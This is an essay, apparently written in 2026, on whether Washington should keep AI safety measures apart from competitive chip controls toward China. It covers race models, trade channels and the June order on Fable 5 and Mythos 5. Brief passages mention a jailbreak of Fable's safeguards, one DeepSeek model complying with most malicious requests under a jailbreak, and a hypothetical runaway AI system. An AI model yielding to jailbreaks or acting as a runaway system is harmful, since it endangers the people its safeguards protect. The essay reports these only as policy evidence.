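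An agreement could be very valuable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing human scientists in every field. Without a common rule, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each may use to make models more capable stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan models companies, not states. Even so, the comparison gives a reason to value a binding common rule far more than one side's restraint.

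A government usually has several possible agreements in view, and bundling safety measures with competitive ones can make each less likely, so the expected losses add up. Suppose an exchange of incident warnings is worth 10 and bundling cuts its chance from 60 to 55 per cent, while a binding limit is worth 400 and bundling cuts its chance from 3 to 2 per cent. The expected losses are 0.5 and 4, so most of the harm comes from the agreement that was unlikely anyway. If Washington would refuse a binding limit in any case, as Trump did in 2026, only the loss of 0.5 remains. A president who cares what a successor could negotiate therefore has more reason to keep the measures apart.

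### The case for a lead as leverage

Some defenders of the chip controls argue instead that an agreement depends on pressure. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argues that Beijing fears falling further behind in AI more than it fears what terrorists might do with a model. He estimated in May 2026 that China was eight months behind, and he says Beijing believes it can close that gap. As long as it believes this, he argues, it will refuse any limit that would stop it catching up.

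He sees three options for Washington: loosen the controls and hope that a stronger China keeps its word, wait for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis, or tighten the controls until China can no longer expect to catch up. He prefers the third. He estimates that closing the loopholes could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American computing power and China will produce only about 2 per cent as much as US firms in 2026. With a lead that large, he argues, American AI would itself look like a threat to China's security, and Beijing would make concessions in return for even modest limits on it. He also expects China to keep such an agreement, since Washington's better models would help detect and punish cheating.

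Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, also argues that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. According to the paper, a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and help them influence safety practices in China. The argument isn't wrong just because Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors.

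Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew on the same idea at the Beijing summit that month. According to the online magazine Domino Theory, he told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States was. His remark compares an American lead with a Chinese one, so it doesn't show that a two-year American lead would bring more agreement than an eight-month one.

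The timing gives the leverage view some support. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026. The company quotes a Chinese security analyst who said that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. The next month, the two presidents agreed to restart AI talks. But Mythos also showed both governments that AI had become more dangerous. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, someone who had worked on the issue under Biden says Mythos made the Trump administration take it more seriously, so at least part of the change was in Washington.

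The same participant recalls that Beijing first gave Biden's proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy with the export controls. McGuire, who worked for the same administration, writes that China has long sought such a dialogue. Both may be right about different years. If Beijing did want to talk, Washington needed leverage only to get Beijing to agree to limits, and Washington has never made an offer that would test whether its leverage was enough.

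### The critics of leverage

Paul Triolo, the adviser on China, objects that Anthropic doesn't explain how safety talks would survive the diplomatic effects of tighter controls. Domino Theory reports that he also thinks a strategy of publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". This second objection is to how Americans justify the controls, and would apply even if the controls were wise.

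Triolo made the case at greater length in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He wrote that researchers first proposed governing AI through computing power to prevent misuse by anyone, and that in 2021 and 2022 the idea became a plan for slowing China, partly through think tanks whose staff later joined the White House and the Commerce Department. If he is right, American officials used a safety idea for a competitive purpose, and a Chinese reader who knew the history would have some reason to distrust later proposals to monitor chips. But many of the people involved may have sincerely thought China was the most likely source of misuse. Triolo also wrote that American policy had blocked an international safety regime and would continue to do so. The two governments agreed to the incident channel of September 2026 while the controls were in force, which is evidence against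 his prediction for modest agreements but not for demanding ones.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would give up some of the controls. He calls them "an act of aggression" and notes that they didn't stop China from building powerful AI. According to The Wire China, he wants a safety agreement like those between Washington and Moscow on nuclear weapons. But if the controls have failed and don't hurt China, Beijing would concede little to have them removed. Offering to trade them away makes more sense if they raise Chinese companies' costs considerably without stopping them. Executives at those companies say something close to this, describing a shortage of chips as their main constraint.

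Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied the sharing of nuclear safety technology, disputes the timetable behind the case for a lead. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change armies and economies. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a two-year lead in 2028 is worth less, and the controls' side effects, such as a separate Chinese chip industry, matter more. One reader replied that Ding hardly considers that AI might speed up its own development. By late 2026, the leading American laboratories were reporting that AI did a growing share of their research. Armies could still be slow to adopt AI even if the models improve quickly.

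Ding also doubts that a large American lead produces safer results, and thinks tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if chips become a means of verification. He accepts that "the juice might be worth the squeeze", and mainly asks Anthropic to admit the downside.

### Having controls and bundling them

Most of these arguments are about whether to have controls at all, and only a few concern bundling.

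| Argument | Bearing on having controls | Bearing on bundling |
|---|---|---|
| A wide lead makes Beijing readier to accept limits | For | Indirect |
| A wide lead gives American laboratories time for caution | For | None |
| Tighter controls antagonise Beijing | Against | None |
| The controls have failed, so Washington should trade them for a pact | Against | None |
| Tighter controls make verification by chip harder | Against | Some, if one device would serve both |
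| Accusing China of theft and authoritarian ambition spoils safety talks | None | Against mixing the two in public argument |
| Safety talks should leave export controls off the agenda | None | For separate talks |

The last argument in the table is McGuire's. He wants a dialogue confined to safety while Washington tightens the controls outside it, which keeps the two subjects apart in negotiation. But he also justifies a competitive measure on safety grounds, calling maximum pressure the best way to achieve long-term AI safety. Anthropic likewise puts its hopes for safety talks and its proposals for tighter controls in one document.

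Someone can accept that controls provide leverage and still want to keep safety and competitive measures apart. Suppose the chance of a safety agreement is 10 per cent without controls and 20 per cent with controls that Washington openly calls competitive. Suppose also that labelling the controls as safety measures lowers the chance to 14 per cent, a loss of 6 percentage points. If the label's benefits are worth only 4 points, the government should drop it. This holds even if the critics are right and the chance without controls is 30 per cent, because the label still lowers the chance of agreement by 6 points. The dispute over leverage affects the case for controls but not this comparison.

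American leverage could weaken or strengthen the case for separation. If China signed an agreement because it feared American power and expected Washington to catch any cheating, it would need less faith in American motives, and a false safety label on earlier restrictions would matter less. But the kind of agreement McGuire describes would also limit American models, so China would have to trust Washington to keep to those limits. A government with a two-year lead and little to fear from a Chinese withdrawal could break them without much consequence. Beijing would then have few things to rely on other than Washington's sincerity about safety, and an earlier false label would do more harm.

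### What race models say about a larger lead

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of technology races that help test whether a lead makes the leader safer. None of these models includes how a measure is labeled or whether it is a pretext, so they are relevant to combining safety and competitive measures only through what they show about hostility and trust.

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds powerful AI first, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The "enmity" *e* therefore measures how much it minds losing. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, a leader that is Δ ahead of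 the runner-up chooses

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning equals that lower safety level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). It prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* × *e* is no more than Δ, so Δ ÷ *e* is the most safety the leader can maintain without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

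With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If new chip controls widen the lead to 0.5 but raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.625 and the risk rises to 37.5 per cent. A restriction makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity.

A false label doesn't increase the lead, so any enmity it creates lowers safety with no offsetting gain. If it raised enmity from 0.60 to 0.65 while the lead stayed at 0.5, safety would fall from 0.83 to 0.77. But enmity here means how bad a team thinks its rival's success would be, so annoyance at American hypocrisy would count only if it convinced Beijing that an American victory would be worse for China than it had thought.

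Ding quotes this paper against Anthropic, but the passage he quotes is about the number of teams in the race. Its result on the size of the lead favours Anthropic, as long as enmity stays the same. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find close races dangerous, because states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. States that learn they are far apart compete less.

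The laggard's behaviour matters too, because an accident in its laboratories could harm both sides. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will gamble, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. The model cannot show whether 18 months would put China too far behind to gamble or just far enough behind to be desperate. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that under a common jailbreaking technique one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. The company offers these figures as a reason to keep China behind, but they are also what one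 would expect if being behind makes laboratories less careful.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states that can each race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and vary how much the states fear it. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they fear catastrophe a great deal. When one is ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. In a case they call "Trust", each state would pause if it expected the other to, and would race if it didn't. A perceived pretext could change the result in that case, by making Beijing doubt an American promise to pause. It would make no difference if the states feared catastrophe so little that they would race anyway, or so much that they would pause anyway. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute,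 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model isn't built on the assumption that a pause is achievable.

Also, a lead helps safety only if the leader gives it up by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the leading model is ahead of safety research. When the leader holds back, its rival catches up, and then both keep pace with safety research. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and hold its lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a government that wants the largest possible lead for as long as possible is not behaving like a leader that intends to pause.

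In this model too, the leader's choice to race or slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do. Over a middle range of danger, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. In one example, a leader whose rival will never slow down earns 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit rate by racing at once and 0.340 by slowing down, so it races. It would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same after catching up.

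A very large lead can also remove the leader's reason to make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries, much as nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that renounce the bomb. When the rewards of coming first are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the laggard can no longer threaten to resume the race, the leader has no reason to keep sharing. This is a problem for McGuire's plan, because maximum pressure might make Beijing willing to sign just when Washington no longer saw any need to.

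Experimental evidence is thinner. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback. The preregistered predictions failed, since neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor a player's taste for risk made a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so. When both had just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Unlike an AI catastrophe, the setback hurt only the player who had taken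 the risk. The experiment is weak evidence that a lead makes people careful, and better evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices.

Together, the models support Anthropic's claim that a close race is dangerous for the leader. They give much less support to the idea that widening the lead makes the world safer, because safety also depends on how hostile the laggard becomes and whether the leader ever slows down.

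### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures seem impossible to separate into safety and competitive parts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists threats from AI models that anyone can download, and hardware that could help against each. Chips could log training runs to reveal when someone strips out a model's safeguards, or cap unapproved computing to hinder work on biological weapons. They could also check their own location to enforce export controls. One chip could do all of these things.

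Keeping the measures apart means separating rules and their reasons, so one device can still serve two rules. A government can ask of each provision whether it would still want it if one of the aims disappeared. It would want logs of dangerous training runs even if it had no rivals, and would apply that rule to its own companies. A rule that disables chips only in China would be of no use to it unless it also wanted to restrict China. Where a single provision does serve both aims, such as a threshold that officials chose with both in mind, the honest course is to say so. Rivals would still have some suspicion, but less than if the government claimed a single noble purpose.

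Separation is harder when an official sincerely wants a lead for the sake of safety, as Amodei does. Calling the chip controls purely competitive would hide that official's real reason, so a crude form of separation would itself create a pretext. The official can avoid this by explaining that the controls work by holding China back, that Washington hopes to use the time to make AI safer, and how it will do so. Beijing may still dislike the plan or think it mistaken, but it would know how the controls were supposed to work and could check whether the promised safety work followed.

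### The temptation to conceal

One objection is that if the harm comes from what the rival perceives, a government could avoid it by hiding its motives better. The objection is logically valid, because the three premises give no reason to reject a pretext that nobody discovers.

The test can include concealment. Suppose, as before, that an agreement is worth 100 and has a 20 per cent chance under separation. A perfectly hidden pretext would keep that 20 per cent and also gain 4. If someone exposed it, the chance would fall to 5 per cent. With *d* as the probability of exposure,

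value of concealment = (0.20 − 0.15 × *d*) × 100 + 4 = 24 − 15 × *d*

Separation is worth 20, so concealment pays if the chance of exposure is below about 27 per cent.

Washington is unlikely to keep the chance that low for long. Many officials, legislators and company lawyers help write export controls, and some of them want credit for beating China. American leaders have also said so often that they want dominance that there is little left to hide. Even secret agencies struggle to hide a pretext for as long as an AI agreement would have to last. The press exposed the CIA's vaccination ruse about two months after the raid on bin Laden, and the listening equipment in the UN's cameras in Iraq after about three years.

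The calculation also overstates the benefits of concealment, because it assumes that Beijing would believe the cover story. Chinese ministries dispute almost every reason Washington gives. The same disbelief makes separating safety and competitive measures less effective if the government only improves its press releases. But a government that separates them can also give evidence of its sincerity by accepting a burden itself, such as applying its safety rules to its own companies.

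People who object to official deception on other grounds don't need this calculation. Giving a false reason for a control misleads voters and allies as well as rivals, and makes it harder for legislators to judge whether the control works. These harms would strengthen the case for separation even if no agreement with China were possible.

### One label and a habit of labelling

Habitually using misleading labels does a lot of harm, even if a single one may do no measurable harm. An official who applied the test to each measure separately might therefore approve every one and still ruin the chance of an agreement.

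If the harms simply add up, ten labels that each do Washington more good than harm will also do more good than harm together. The objection therefore holds only if there is a threshold, like the one in Kydd's theory of trust. Suppose Beijing cooperates as long as it sees at least a 50 per cent chance that Washington is sincere, and its estimate starts at 60 per cent. Each bundled measure gains Washington 4 and lowers the estimate by three points. The first three bring it to 51 per cent and appear harmless. The fourth brings it to 48 per cent and ends cooperation worth 20, which is more than the 16 Washington gained from all four measures.

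An official who knew the threshold would stop after three. Because nobody knows it and different departments make the decisions, a general policy is safer than judging case by case. The harm from a label also falls mostly on the diplomats who later have to propose an agreement, rather than on the department or company that benefits from it. A government should therefore apply the test to the practice as a whole, comparing the chance of agreement after years of separation with the chance after years of bundling.

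Defenders of bundling can also appeal to the threshold. If Beijing's trust is already well below it, as it may be for inspections of data centres, one more label makes no difference, whether misleading or honest. An administration that begins to separate its measures after years of mixing them can expect little in return at first.

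## Keeping the two apart in practice

On its own, a government can do much of the work of separating safety measures from competitive ones. Washington can write separate rules for each, whatever Beijing thinks. Separate talks on safety require Beijing's agreement, so methods that depend on talks are less reliable than those that depend on drafting.

### Stating the aim and binding domestic companies

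Officials can first separate the two aims when they draft a rule, by stating in the text which aim each provision serves. A state seeking a competitive advantage could write the same words, so the statement proves little until people can compare it with how officials apply and defend the rule.

Being open about a competitive motive can hurt a government in court as well as in Congress. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid bans and quotas on exports, with an exception for a country's "essential security interests" but none for keeping a technological lead. China challenged the first chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and Washington would have weakened its own defence by calling them purely competitive. A government that has both security and competitive motives can reduce this harm by stating both.

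China's Commerce Ministry could use the same method. Its October draft lists AI models and solar-cell manufacturing methods in one catalogue, and the ministry could label some of the AI entries with misuse as the reason and the solar ones with industrial advantage. In either country, a label no longer works once officials give legislators one reason for a provision and foreign diplomats another.

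Officials also have to choose what triggers the rule. If the trigger is a measured danger, the rule binds domestic companies too, which a competitive state would rarely accept. Amodei's June essay, as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance summarises it, proposes rules modelled on aviation regulation. Any AI system trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need testing and an outside audit, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Aviation regulators likewise ground an unsafe type of aircraft whichever airline owns it.

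Even-handed criteria would also burden domestic companies, especially the smallest. They can still affect countries unevenly. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Most leading Chinese models would therefore fail a test of whether safeguards withstand a determined user, while some closed American models would pass. Even if the test measured the danger accurately, it could look like a trade barrier.

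Drafters can check whether a rule singles out foreign models by applying its criteria to existing models before publishing it. If only foreign models fail, the drafters should expect suspicion and explain the result in advance. Once the rule is in force, a growing list of waivers for domestic companies would show that it no longer binds them.

### Refusing to sell safety rules and saying when they end

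A government that relaxes a safety rule in exchange for money or an unrelated favour gives rivals good reason to think the rule was never about safety. The revenue-sharing licences for Nvidia's chips gave them similar reason to doubt that the chip restrictions were about security. A government can still relax a rule in return for something that reduces the danger the rule was meant to address. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after Anthropic accepted security commitments, which was a proper exchange if those commitments addressed the danger behind the order.

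Refusing to trade leaves negotiators with less to offer. Shi's *Climate crisis* describes how China treated climate diplomacy as part of a grand bargain, while the Biden administration would not trade concessions for progress on climate. That left its envoy, John Kerry, in "an almost impossible position". Separation doesn't require quite so much restraint. Washington couldn't bargain with safety rules, but it could still offer tariff cuts or chip licences, which it can openly describe as competitive. If it traded chips for safety promises, though, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next promise until Washington made another concession.

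An early sign of trouble is a safety rule appearing on the same list as unrelated goods. Before the New York talks of September 2026, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the meetings would cover AI, trade and rare earths, with a flexible agenda. Asia Times expected frontier model risks and intellectual property protection to lead the agenda at the summit that followed. There is no evidence that anyone traded a safety rule at either meeting, but the agendas would have made such a trade easy to propose.

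If a state publishes its conditions for lifting a restriction, others can check its motive over time. A state concerned with safety would lift the restriction once the danger had passed, while one seeking a competitive advantage would look for a reason to keep it. The June order had no published conditions. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted it after reviewing the national security concerns. But Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, points out that the department never explained the order. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the danger had passed or what would lead the department to reimpose the order.

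Published conditions have drawbacks. Companies can design products that just meet them, as Nvidia did with its chips for China, and the conditions may reveal which attacks worry the government most. A government may also still feel uneasy about lifting a rule once its condition for doing so has been met. It can limit these problems by publishing the kind of test and the required result while keeping the test questions secret. If officials tighten the condition whenever someone meets it, without citing new evidence of danger, rivals will reasonably conclude that it was never the real condition.

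### The AI dialogue in the trade channel

The US–China dialogue of 2026 could have been run through a different channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry, not its Commerce Ministry, announced in May that the presidents had agreed to hold it. The same month, according to the Foreign Ministry, Foreign Minister Wang Yi described two working channels between the governments, one political and diplomatic and the other economic.

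The dialogue went to the economic side, apparently because of who was available. A senior American official told Curi and Caputo that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were "the point guys on China", so it made sense for Bessent to lead. He had also helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the administration, and companies trusted him.

In the Chinese text that 每经网 published on 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry then explicitly placed the dialogue "under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (*zai Zhong-Mei jingmao cuoshang jizhi xia*, 在中美经贸磋商机制下) and said follow-up work would stay there. The rest of the round dealt with tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

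This arrangement helps because the officials involved can reach both presidents and work fast. According to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026), economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI on the Sunday, and the presidents agreed to one at their summit that week.

But the trade channel invites bargaining. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's job is to get export controls lifted, so its officials will raise chips, and they can hold back cooperation on safety until they get an answer. The arrangement also gives the Americans conflicting roles. Xiao notes that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies in the summer. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. His department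 also helped write November's remote-access rule. So a Chinese official who receives a safety proposal from Bessent can't easily tell which of his roles it comes from.

It is harder to say whether the trade channel makes the dialogue more fragile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety dialogue with its own channel has a 25 per cent chance each year of being ended by a political quarrel, and so a 75 per cent chance of surviving. Inside the trade channel, it also faces a 20 per cent chance that the trade talks collapse and end it. But both governments want the trade deals, so they have more reason to protect the channel, and the risk from political quarrels might fall to 10 per cent. The dialogue would then have a 72 per cent chance of surviving (0.9 × 0.8). On these figures the two arrangements are about equally durable, and the stronger argument for moving the dialogue is that it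 would reduce bargaining and bring in people who know the subject.

The incident channel needs such people now. The September agreement left the channel's details open, and neither government had publicly settled them by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, the adviser on China, had expected the first talks to try to settle basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner. Engineers would have to do much of that work, and tariff negotiators could contribute little to it.

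Bessent has tried to separate the two subjects when he speaks. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He also discussed the trade deficit and tariff cuts in that speech. After the Shenzhen meeting he said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also spoke about Trump's "very firm line" on chip sales to China.

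Bessent's claim about the military understanding is plausible. A promise that humans will decide on major military operations would bind both armies, and neither country would have to give up chips or markets to keep it. But the claim of separation is hard to verify without a joint text. The defence ministries that would have to carry out the promise are also not part of the trade mechanism. If only the trade negotiators handle the promise, the people who command the weapons may never discuss what it means.

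A practical compromise would keep the current political leadership and give the detailed work to a separate group. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly, along with emergency contact points in designated agencies. The American members could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and doesn't issue export licences. The group would have limited authority, since technical staff can't commit their governments and would have to refer anything important to senior officials. The separation would be failing if trade officials filled the technical group's seats, or if a government postponed one of its meetings because of a tariff dispute.

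### The timing of new restrictions

Xiao's advice to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue could help the talks, though it would do little to prove sincerity, since timing is weak evidence of motive. Chinese officials who favour talks have to defend them at home, and a new restriction gives their opponents an argument. It also takes up time at the meeting. China's complaints about chips filled much of the Geneva talks in 2024, and a new rule announced that week would have left even less time for safety.

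Following the advice can hold up restrictions for long periods when leaders meet often. Trump and Xi planned four meetings for 2026, in May, September, November and December. A quiet period of 30 days before each would have covered about 115 days, nearly a third of the year. American agencies could not have issued new restrictions from 20 October until the middle of December. The remote-access rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting and would have had to wait about a month. That delay would probably have done little harm, because the rule already gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. A month's delay could do much more harm if a dangerous model were spreading.

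A quiet period for new rules around meetings needs an exception for emergencies. It should also bind both sides, because China published its own draft export controls on AI between the September and November meetings. Agencies could also announce new rules on fixed dates, so that nobody reads a message into the timing. Either side could abuse the arrangement. The Americans could rush out rules just before the period begins, and the Chinese could propose a meeting whenever a rule is due.

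### Outside judges of the risk

When a government gains from a restriction and also decides how dangerous the restricted technology is, other governments give its finding little weight. An outside body can assess the danger instead. The United Nations did something similar for weapons inspections when it staffed UNMOVIC with its own employees rather than experts on loan from governments.

The June order shows that outside testing achieves little if the government can ignore it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. The government still acted on a report of a much narrower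 one, and has not said whether it consulted the outside testers first. It may have had good reasons, since testers can miss things.

The rival also has to accept the judge, and a British institute may be acceptable to Washington and London but not to Beijing. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science whose advisers include people nominated by many governments, has a better chance. Xiao, writing in Beijing, uses its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and effects on society) to propose an agenda for the dialogue. But describing kinds of risk isn't enough to decide whether a particular model is safe to release, and a panel making that decision would need access to company secrets. The panel would also take time, so governments would still need the power to act alone for a few weeks while it worked.

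Outside judgement is not a real check on a government that chooses the judge after seeing the likely answer, or that overrules findings without giving a reason. Similarly, a company that hires and pays its own auditor, and can replace it the next year, may get more lenient audits.

### When the rival refuses separation

Beijing has previously rejected the idea of protecting cooperation on one issue from wider disputes, in terms that would apply to AI. On 1 September 2021, Wang Yi spoke by video to US climate envoy John Kerry, who was in Tianjin for climate talks. Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. According to *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that such cooperation "cannot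 be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations". He also asked Washington to stop treating China as a threat and a rival, and to stop "containing and suppressing China all over the world".

Kerry answered that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", according to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, a Reuters report. Wang spoke 13 months before the first chip controls, so China's resistance to separating climate from other disputes didn't begin with them. That resistance was also partly a bargaining position. Ten weeks later, the two governments issued a joint declaration on climate at the Glasgow summit, although relations had not otherwise improved.

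China acted on the principle the following year. On 5 August 2022 it announced eight countermeasures, citing Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as the reason for all of them. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three cancelled sets of military talks and five suspensions, which covered climate talks, counternarcotics, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime and the return of illegal immigrants. None of the suspended work concerned Taiwan. China and the United States didn't agree to restore the military talks until November 2023.

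In July 2024 China halted arms control consultations with the US, which the two governments had held only once, the previous November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that continuing US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said the US had to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions" for dialogue before the consultations could resume. That requirement is as hard to test as anything in the June order. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, counts four arms packages that Washington had approved or announced since the first consultation, worth just over $1 billion in total. The State Department replied that China "undermines strategic stability" by tying the talks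 to the sales.

At the same press conference, a journalist asked Lin about tighter chip controls. He condemned them as overstretching national security but didn't suspend anything over them or cite them as a reason for halting the arms control talks. Perfectly separating safety measures on AI from competitive ones would therefore not have prevented either suspension, because both were about Taiwan.

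Separation can remove one reason for Beijing to distrust a safety proposal, but it can't protect a safety dialogue from tensions elsewhere in the US-China relationship. Even if Beijing refuses to cooperate, Washington can still carry out much of the method by stating its aims, binding its own companies and publishing conditions for lifting a rule.

Negotiators could also prepare for a suspension by agreeing in advance that incident warnings will continue while meetings are on hold, because a government under attack by a runaway AI system needs the warning most when relations are bad. The US–Soviet hotline worked this way, and the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Beijing might still leave a message unanswered, as it did with the Pentagon's call in 2023. But refusals can end, and Faisal reports that Trump said in November 2026 that China had agreed to three-way talks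 with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risk, more than two years after China halted the earlier consultations.

### Splitting the June 2026 order

The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a useful case for redesign because it explained so little. Anthropic thought the government was worried about a jailbreak. The Washington Examiner attributed the order to a hacking incident linked to China. These reasons call for different rules, and the government could have written a separate rule for each.

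| | The order of 12 June | A safety rule | A competitive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | National security, without details | To stop models from helping with cyberattacks | To keep the strongest American models from Chinese companies |
| Who must comply | Anthropic | Every developer whose model exceeds a set level of hacking ability | Every American developer |
| Who loses access | All foreign nationals, including Anthropic's staff | All users, for the unsafe functions only | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China |
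| Evidence | Verbal | A test that an outside laboratory can repeat | A published estimate of what access would add to Chinese capability |
| When it ends | No published condition | When the repaired model passes the same test | At a yearly review, or when equal models are available elsewhere |

The safety rule would drop nationality, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. It would also force the government to compare companies. If an outside laboratory had confirmed Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same flaws, the government would have had to restrict those models too or accept that the problem was too minor to justify a suspension. Anthropic warned that applying the order's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Officials who disagreed would have had to show what Fable could do that the others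 couldn't. They would also have needed a separate finding on Mythos 5, because the jailbreak Anthropic described concerned Fable.

The competitive rule would have changed less at first, because Anthropic already refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership. The rule would mainly have extended that policy to Anthropic's American competitors. It would also have spared users in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Checking who owns a corporate customer is much easier, so the competitive rule would probably not have led to a worldwide shutdown.

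The Chinese government would still have called the competitive rule containment, and it would have been largely right about the rule's purpose. It would have had fewer grounds to object to the safety rule, because Chinese laboratories could have run the same test on their own models and the technical group could have compared the results.

Some of the order's safety effects are hard to separate from its competitive effects. Fable is dangerous because it can find flaws in software, an ability that Anthropic says defenders use every day to keep systems safe. Keeping that ability from foreigners makes some attacks harder, but it also leaves foreign companies with weaker software than American ones, whatever the government intends and however it words the order.

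Proof of a Chinese hacking operation would be even harder to fit into the table, because the danger would then depend on who was using the model. A limit on Chinese users would both reduce the risk of attack and widen the American lead. The government might also be unable to publish the evidence if it came from intelligence sources. It could show the evidence to a few outside experts with security clearances, but they would be Americans or allies, and Beijing would have no reason to trust them.

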